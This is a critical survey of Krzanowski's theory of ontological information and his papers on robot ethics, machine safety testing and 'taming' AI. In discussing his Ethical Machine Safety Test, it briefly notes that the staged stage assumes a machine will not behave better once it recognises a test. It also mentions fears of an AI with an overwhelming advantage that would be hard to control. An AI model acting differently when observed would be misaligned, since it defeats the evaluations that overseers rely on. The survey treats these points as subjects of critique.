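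Mścisławski also finds too little physics in the theory. Krzanowski places information in space and time as if they were a stage, but in general relativity spacetime is itself part of physical reality, so information should be involved in its structure. The main texts from 2020 and 2022 also lack any link to quantum theory, including the Kochen–Specker theorem. Roughly, that theorem rules out giving every measurable quantity a definite value that doesn't depend on how it is measured, which matters to anyone who thinks that information exists before anyone looks. Mścisławski suggests two possible reasons for the omission but leaves the matter open. Perhaps the quantum world needs no special treatment, or perhaps metaphysics shouldn't depend on theories that may soon change.

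He also asks whether information belongs to physical reality as a whole or each structure has its own, whether it causes anything, and where it comes from. When a structure changes, he asks whether its information changes too or had already determined the change. There are over thirty ways to quantify information, and he asks which should come first and what they measure.

Mścisławski considers the idea that information is a potential for creating structures, which he credits to private correspondence with Krzanowski. So the two men discussed the theory, but no published reply has been found, and Krzanowski's 2025 survey does not cite the criticism. Mścisławski adds that the book partly clears up some of the ambiguities.

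Polak, a frequent co-author, is much warmer. He likens the book's orderly argument to the style of Thomas Aquinas, and most of his corrections are small. For example, he points out that Jacek Jadacki is a philosopher and pianist, not a computer scientist. He says that Mścisławski's ideas contributed significantly to his review, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

Polak's best suggestion is to study what scientists do with the concept instead of what they say about it. He admits that this was practically impossible at the time, because so few studies used the concept. This admission is hard to reconcile with his statement, in the same review, that the book reconstructs a concept "actually used in science", and it weakens the fourth step of Krzanowski's argument.

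### Can it be physical and not be structure?

Krzanowski and Polak call information "physical" in the sense that it forms or shapes physical phenomena, not that it is made of matter or particles. They can therefore call it physical without contradiction, even though it isn't a material object. Their claim that information isn't structure is harder to defend. They argue that we don't know precisely what structure is, or which kind of structure would be information. But that uncertainty is a reason to leave the question open, not to deny that information is structure.

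Could two teacups contain different information if they were alike in every detail, down to the arrangement of their atoms? If not, a cup's organisation completely determines its information, and it is hard to see what the word "information" adds to "organisation". If they could, no measurement would reveal the difference, although Krzanowski and Polak call information observable and measurable. Saying that information is responsible for the cup's shape doesn't help, because the potter, the clay and the kiln already explain that.

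Krzanowski could reply that a magnetic field is also invisible and that we know it by its effects. But physicists have equations that connect the field to those effects and predict new ones. He offers nothing comparable, and in 2025 he wrote that ontological information had as yet no physical interpretation. His theory is clearest where he equates information with organisation, as in the abstract of his 2020 article on epistemic information, which mentions "structures and forms of objects". That version is plausible but much less ambitious.

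### Mass, snowflakes and Burgin's theory

The most recent full account is *Information – Modern Theories* (Krzanowski, 2025), a long survey that also tests the theory on newer questions. One is whether information has mass, as the physicist Melvin Vopson claims. Vopson starts from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit releases heat of at least k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. He divides that energy by the speed of light squared to get a mass. At room temperature the result is about 3 × 10⁻³⁸ kilograms per bit, so a terabyte of data would weigh about as much as one heavy atom.

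Krzanowski replies that punching holes in a card adds information but makes the card lighter, so information would have negative mass. This doesn't refute Vopson, who limits his claim to digital memory, and Krzanowski concedes that Vopson must mean something else. His better argument is that recording a bit on magnetic tape only rearranges the tape's magnetic regions, so any change in energy belongs to the tape. Here he follows Burgin and Mikkilineni's *Is Information Physical and Does It Have Mass?* (2022), which rejects the idea that information is a form of matter. The heat Landauer described also escapes into the surroundings when the bit is erased, so it doesn't show that the stored bit had any extra mass.

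The survey then covers what happens to information when an object disappears. Krzanowski returns to the snowflake, which he had used as an objection to Turek and now uses as his main example. A snowflake forms and melts, but he holds that its information does not vanish with it. He now describes information as "latent order", nature's potential to form organised things, which lasts as long as nature does. Philosophers' theories of how ordinary objects persist therefore don't apply to it.

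This answers one of Mścisławski's questions, since information no longer changes when structures do. But if all snowflakes express the same permanent potential, that potential can't explain why one has different branches from another. It is also unclear how anyone would count the bits in a potential, as the first corollary requires. Krzanowski suggests that latent order may locally counteract the tendency of entropy, or disorder, to increase. Snowflakes can form without such a counterforce, because water vapour gives off heat as it freezes, and this raises the entropy of the surrounding air by more than the crystal's entropy falls.

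The potential resembles the central idea of Mark Burgin's general theory of information, which defines information as the capacity of things to change other things. In the physical world this capacity is ontological information, and in minds it is mental information, which includes the epistemic kind. In the survey, Krzanowski prefers this theory and considers it deeper than Floridi's, which covers only meaningful information. One sentence in the survey reverses the ranking, but it contradicts the abstract and the conclusion, so he almost certainly swapped the abbreviations.

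Burgin also drew on Krzanowski's book, according to Polak, and Burgin's theory gives ontological information the causal role that Krzanowski had left unexplored. But the survey describes ontological and mental information in Burgin's theory as "unrelated, yet complementary", whereas in Krzanowski's theory ontological information is the main source of epistemic information.

The survey opens with eight questions and objections from other people, and several of these directly challenge his view. He took them from unpublished notes of the discussion at an online conference that the Polish Academy of Arts and Sciences' Commission for Philosophy of Science held on 1 and 2 December 2022, and he doesn't name the speakers. One is the question of what information is if a physical structure only represents it. Another is the suggestion that "information", "form" and "structure" may be synonyms at the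 most basic level of nature.

The most direct challenge comes from a participant who imagined a universe with no organisms able to perceive or use information. The participant thought that only matter and energy would be left, along with whatever else physicists might add. Krzanowski has to answer that the information would still be there. But he and the participant could agree about every snowflake and atom in that universe, so no observation could show which of them was right. He would need to identify something that his concept explains and "organisation" does not, and he hasn't yet done so.

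## What has he argued about robots and AI?

Krzanowski wants robots to judge situations as a wise person would, but he also thinks that machines will always differ fundamentally from people. These two ideas are hard to combine. His 2020 papers with Polak on robot ethics are mainly about the first. The second underlies most of his later work on AI, as well as a safety test he designed with Kamil Trombik, a historian of the Kraków circle.

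### Practical wisdom for robots

In *Ethics in autonomous robots as philosophy in silico*, Polak and Krzanowski (2020) argue that programming a robot with moral rules, scores or probabilities, as machine ethics has mostly done, doesn't give it human-like ethics. Moral decisions concern particular situations, and a general rule always leaves out some details, so it will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. They conclude that adding more rules won't improve the decisions.

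Polak and Krzanowski's alternative is phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation. As they read Aristotle, nobody can write this ability down as a set of rules. A wise person reasons from the case to the principle and decides by intuitively foreseeing the consequences. The goal is eudaimonia, or a good life, but they would have a robot aim for the good of the people involved.

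Following a rule can lead to a different action from the one practical judgement would recommend. In an invented example, a care robot is programmed to remind an elderly woman about her tablets, repeat the reminder every ten minutes, and phone her daughter after three refusals. One evening the woman refuses her sleeping tablet because she is waiting for the hospital to ring about her husband. After three reminders, the robot phones her daughter and ties up the line. A sensible carer would leave her alone, because skipping one sleeping tablet does little harm, while missing the hospital's call could matter a great deal.

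The programmer could add an exception for evenings when she expects a call. A week later she refuses her heart tablet and gives the same reason, but her husband is already home and she is confused. Now the exception stops the robot from phoning the daughter when it should. The robot needed to consider which tablet she was refusing and whether her reason was true, and the next case may depend on something else.

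Even so, the exception improved the rule for evenings like the first one. Rules that sometimes fail can still get better, so Polak and Krzanowski's conclusion is too strong. A care home might also reasonably prefer a rule to a judgement if it can predict only the rule's failures.

If nobody can program practical wisdom, a robot has to learn it. In *Phronetic Ethics in Social Robotics*, Polak and Krzanowski (2020) propose a high-level architecture for such a robot, though they call many of their ideas speculative. In the other paper, they suggest training and testing robots in simulations, as airlines do with pilots. A simulated robot can meet far more situations than a real one, and it can't hurt anybody. According to his author note in that paper, Krzanowski had already developed a class of spatial genetic algorithms, which improve by trial and error, for his London doctorate.

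Simulation would also require philosophers to define their terms. Someone would have to specify what the care robot should remember from the first evening, such as the kind of tablet, the hospital or the woman's tone of voice. Polak and Krzanowski list this as a research problem but do not solve it.

Polak and Krzanowski wrote in 2020 that no robot had yet shown better ethical judgement than people. Large language models have since partly changed this. They learn from huge amounts of text and from people's ratings of their answers, rather than from a rule written for every situation. This is close to the learning that Polak and Krzanowski wanted, although it came from engineering and owed little to Aristotle. A current model can explain why the two tablet cases differ, but looking after someone well for years is still harder than explaining a case well.

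### Wisdom or imitation?

Polak and Krzanowski themselves supply much of the argument for the obvious objection that a machine could only imitate practical wisdom. They call existing robots "ethical zombies", which behave ethically without the mental capacities behind human ethics. They attribute this to the limits of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step computation, and add that extended versions of the model have the same limits. By their reasoning, a robot that had learned from a million simulated evenings would behave better but still lack those capacities, because it would still be running on a computer.

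In the talk abstract *Phronetic Robotics*, Krzanowski and Polak say that a phronetic machine would use intuition instead of stimulus and response, and they challenge AI researchers to build one. In the simulation paper, they leave open how much of phronesis anyone could program, but argue that trying would at least clarify Aristotle's ideas. In *Towards Trusted AI (TAI)*, Polak and Krzanowski (2021) accept that phronesis may be useful "even if only as a guiding concept".

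That justifies the research, but it doesn't show that a computer could ever have the human-like ethics they say robots need. A better reply would be that the woman with the tablets needs a robot that acts well, whatever happens inside it. Krzanowski and Trombik took roughly this position in their work on testing.

### A safety test for machines

In *Just Machine Test (JMT)*, Krzanowski and Trombik (2017) presented a forerunner of their 2021 Ethical Machine Safety Test. They argue that ethics in the full sense requires free will, consciousness and a sense of responsibility, and that no computer can compute these. A machine can have only "m-ethics", a set of rules for its behaviour. It may still "play the ethical game" well enough for people to be safe around it, and they want to test whether it does.

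Krzanowski and Trombik find earlier proposals inadequate. In the moral Turing test, judges put moral questions to a machine and a person and try to tell them apart. Krzanowski and Trombik object that a clever answer may have nothing behind it except software. They also distrust tests built on a single imaginary dilemma, since solving one is little evidence that a machine can solve another. They are more sympathetic to the philosopher James Moor, who wanted to compare a machine's decisions with human ones in realistic situations and have the machine justify its decisions.

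Their own test has four stages:

1. An interview about the machine's rules and reasoning, using imaginary cases.
2. Staged situations, similar to psychological experiments such as Stanley Milgram's on obedience.
3. Real situations, at first controlled and then open-ended.
4. An apprenticeship in real conditions under close supervision.

The machine must be able to explain its decisions at every stage. For the care robot, an examiner would first ask the robot about refused tablets, then an actor would refuse some, and eventually the robot would work in a real home with a nurse watching. Krzanowski and Trombik compare this to pilot training. They would test only selected machines and use software updates to pass on what those machines learn to compatible ones.

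They are less sure who should judge the results. They suggest a panel but do not settle on one, and they set no pass mark. They reject Turing's figure of 70% because nobody knows what a 70% ethical machine would be. A pass would mean only that the machine is reasonably safe around people in general circumstances, not that it is moral or responsible for what it does.

Even that limited result needs a lot of evidence. If a robot handles 1,000 independent and typical situations without doing harm, the judges can be 95% confident only that its rate of harm is below about 0.3%. A robot that met twenty such situations a day could still do harm about 22 times a year. The apprenticeship would have to be very long or shared among many robots.

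The proposal is closer to a plan for a test than a test, because it has no agreed judges or pass mark. Krzanowski and Trombik also exclude software without a body, because it can't take part in physical situations. But software agents now write and run code, send messages and buy things, so they need a safety test as much as robots do. The staged part of the test assumes that a machine won't behave better when it recognises a test.

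The test doesn't fit well with phronesis (practical wisdom) either, because a robot that has it might not be transparent enough to pass. In their 2021 talk, Polak and Krzanowski said that phronesis does not provide the transparency that explainable AI requires. They thought it more important for a robot to justify its actions than to give a formal explanation of how it reached them.

### What machines take to exist

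In computing, an ontology is the set of categories and relations a program uses, such as "cup", "shelf" and "is on". Meta-ontology is the study of what someone who adopts such a scheme accepts as real, and what would make the scheme true. In *The meta-ontology of AI systems with human-level intelligence* (2022), Krzanowski and Polak apply it to future AI. They hold that such a system would be committed to what exists in the outside world, which is a separate question from how it structures its data.

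Suppose a robot's database lists a cup on shelf 3, but someone has moved it. The database contains no contradiction, so a system that checked only its data would find nothing to correct. A system committed to the world would treat the empty shelf as a reason to change the entry. If it found the cup in pieces, it might also have to change the object's category.

This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't explain how a machine could meet it, since a camera's picture of the empty shelf is also data. AI systems with cameras or search tools can now notice such mismatches and correct themselves, but it is harder to say whether that amounts to commitment to the world. The same doubt applies to people, because their brains receive only nerve signals.

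Krzanowski also thinks that people and machines conceive of the world differently. He wrote in 2024 that they operate in "different ethical, metaphysical, and ontological universes", a passage quoted in *Towards Beneficial AI* (Polak, Niewiarowski and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. He and Polak defend the idea in *Machines are not like us*, a short paper in *Ethical Aspects of AI* (Stacewicz, 2025), with five arguments:

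- **Mind gap.** Even if physical structure fully explains the mind, different physical systems function differently.
- **Embodied mind.** The human mind is tuned to a human body, and a synthetic mind will be tuned to something else.
- **Genetic.** Evolution shaped the human mind for survival, while programmers give machines other purposes.
- **Leibniz.** Two things are identical only if all their properties match, and a human mind and a synthetic one differ in at least one.
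- **Worldview.** Beings with different senses form different pictures of the world.

The Leibniz argument is valid but proves very little. By the same reasoning, no two people have the same kind of mind, because their memories differ. The mind gap argument has a similar weakness, because two things can work differently and still do the same job, as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch do. Neither argument shows that the differences would stop a machine from sharing human values.

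The other three are better because they point to differences that could affect values. A machine that has never been hungry or afraid of dying may not weigh risks as people do. But the genetic argument leaves out that language models learn largely from human writing. They pick up many human concepts from it, though not necessarily human motives, without sharing human evolution.

Krzanowski and Polak conclude that full compatibility is impossible and that people should treat AI systems as "alien artificial agents". They don't discuss the change from their view in 2020, when they wanted robots to "think and make decisions like we do".

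### Taming AI

In 2023, Polak and Krzanowski's *How to Tame Artificial Intelligence?* proposed "Symbiotic AI" as a way for people to live with AI even if it always remains alien. They trace four dangers to the aim of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop's organisers, who founded the field to build machines that learn and make decisions. They think people are losing the power to decide, control over their own thinking and control over technology, while AI has an overwhelming advantage in processing data.

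Polak and Krzanowski would give up the ambition to match or exceed human abilities and make being good for people a technical requirement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already described beneficial machines as ones that pursue human objectives and learn them from human behaviour. Polak and Krzanowski agree with this goal but say that nobody knows how to reach it.

Polak and Krzanowski suggest that humans could live with autonomous robots as an artificial species. Humans have lived with very different species since domesticating dogs about fifteen thousand years ago, without trying to make them human. The aim would be symbiosis, either mutualism, in which both species benefit, or commensalism, in which one benefits and the other is unharmed. The proposal covers only robots that have bodies and form their own meanings from their surroundings. Polak and Krzanowski accept that simpler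 AI is just a tool.

This means designers would stop copying humans and would set requirements for a specific context, such as a care home, instead of for AI in general. They would also pay attention to how fast robots change. Breeders needed many generations to change an animal, but engineers can redesign a robot quickly, and people may not adapt in time.

But most of the five conditions Polak and Krzanowski set are about the public. People should accept AI as a separate species, feel no revulsion at it, and not treat it merely as a tool. They also need to think critically and be open to a new picture of humanity and machines. That is a lot to expect of the public, and it gives engineers little guidance on design.

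Polak and Krzanowski admit that taming AI differs in kind from taming animals and that there is "a lot, if not everything, to learn". The comparison is weakest for the most dangerous kind of AI, one with the overwhelming advantage that they fear. Such an AI would be much harder to tame than animals, because breeders could plan better than their animals and choose which ones reproduced.

The 2025 paper, written with Peter Niewiarowski and John Huss of the University of Akron, develops the biological side. It recommends biomimicry, or copying nature's solutions, partly because brains use little energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, enough to run about a billion brains for a year.

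The method is to find out how a biological structure produces a function and then build something that does the same. Velcro copies the hooks of burdock seeds, which cling to fur and come off again. But Velcro's function was clear from the start, while people still disagree about what beneficial AI should do.

Polak, Niewiarowski and colleagues reply that biology can measure what is beneficial, with symbiosis as the model. They describe symbiosis as a close interaction between two species over much of their lives, a description that also fits a tapeworm and its host. Biology can show which relationships last, but people have to decide which ones they want. They end the paper by asking, among other things, how to tell helpful biological analogies from facile ones.

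### The Internet, Lem and copied brains

According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Krzanowski and Polak argue in *The Internet as an Epistemic Agent* (2022) that the Internet is such an agent because it shapes people's beliefs and worldviews. They compare its effect to psychological conditioning. But an epistemic agent is normally someone who holds beliefs and has reasons for them, so influence alone isn't enough. A misprinted map can mislead thousands of people, but it has no beliefs. Chatbots fit the term better than the Internet of 2022 did, since they give reasons and can revise an answer when someone challenges it.

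Two other joint papers discuss the Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem. The 2021 paper focuses on *The Cyberiad*, his stories about societies of robots, and the 2022 paper connects him with philosophy in technology. Polak and Krzanowski think Lem foresaw the future of information technology better than most scientific experts. This is easier to say in hindsight, because readers can pick out the stories that came true.

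They cite this work in the paper on taming AI, where they wrongly claim that for decades only science fiction writers voiced concern about AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines pursuing purposes that people hadn't really intended. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, published a book in 1976 arguing against leaving human judgement to computers.

In 2020, Polak and Krzanowski suggested that programmers might accidentally give a robot something like a human mental disorder, since nobody fully understands what causes such disorders. Krzanowski took up a related question in 2023 in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, written with Jacob Krzanowski, whom Argument lists as a consulting psychiatrist in London. An exact copy of a depressed person's brain would presumably include whatever in the brain causes the depression.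 Engineers who wanted to leave out the depression would need to know which features belong to the illness and which to the person. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so the problem is still hypothetical.

### Recent work and reception

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on developing artificial consciousness, because conscious machines might suffer on an enormous scale. Krzanowski replied in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) that the argument is unsound as it stands and rests on a category error. But Metzinger's argument is precautionary, so it requires only a serious possibility that machines could suffer. To defeat it, Krzanowski would have to show that there is no such possibility, or that a moratorium would do more harm than good.

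In *Can we have synthetic philosophy?* (2024), Krzanowski asks when a computer-generated text counts as philosophy and who is responsible for its ethical effects. He also co-wrote *Advances of Philosophy in AI* (2024), an open-access book that follows ideas of intelligence from Aristotle to modern AI. His latest AI papers found for this report are the two from 2025.

In 2023 he applied to the Polish funding scheme OPUS-26 for a grant to study the gap between human values and AI. The Pontifical University of John Paul II lists the proposal as accepted for the first stage but gives no final decision. *Towards Beneficial AI*, which covers the same gap, had no external funding. This is slight evidence that he didn't get the grant.

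Other philosophers have paid little attention to these papers. In early 2025 PhilArchive listed two citations of *Phronetic Ethics in Social Robotics*, one each for the meta-ontology paper and the two papers on Lem, and none for the paper on the Internet or the reply to Metzinger. Such indexes miss many citations. *The Conscience of a Machine?* (Wieczorek, 2021), for example, cites the simulation paper. The idea of "artificial phronesis" also has support outside Kraków, where researchers including John Sullins, Shannon Vallor and Antonio Chella work on it. No detailed published criticism of Krzanowski's version has turned up.
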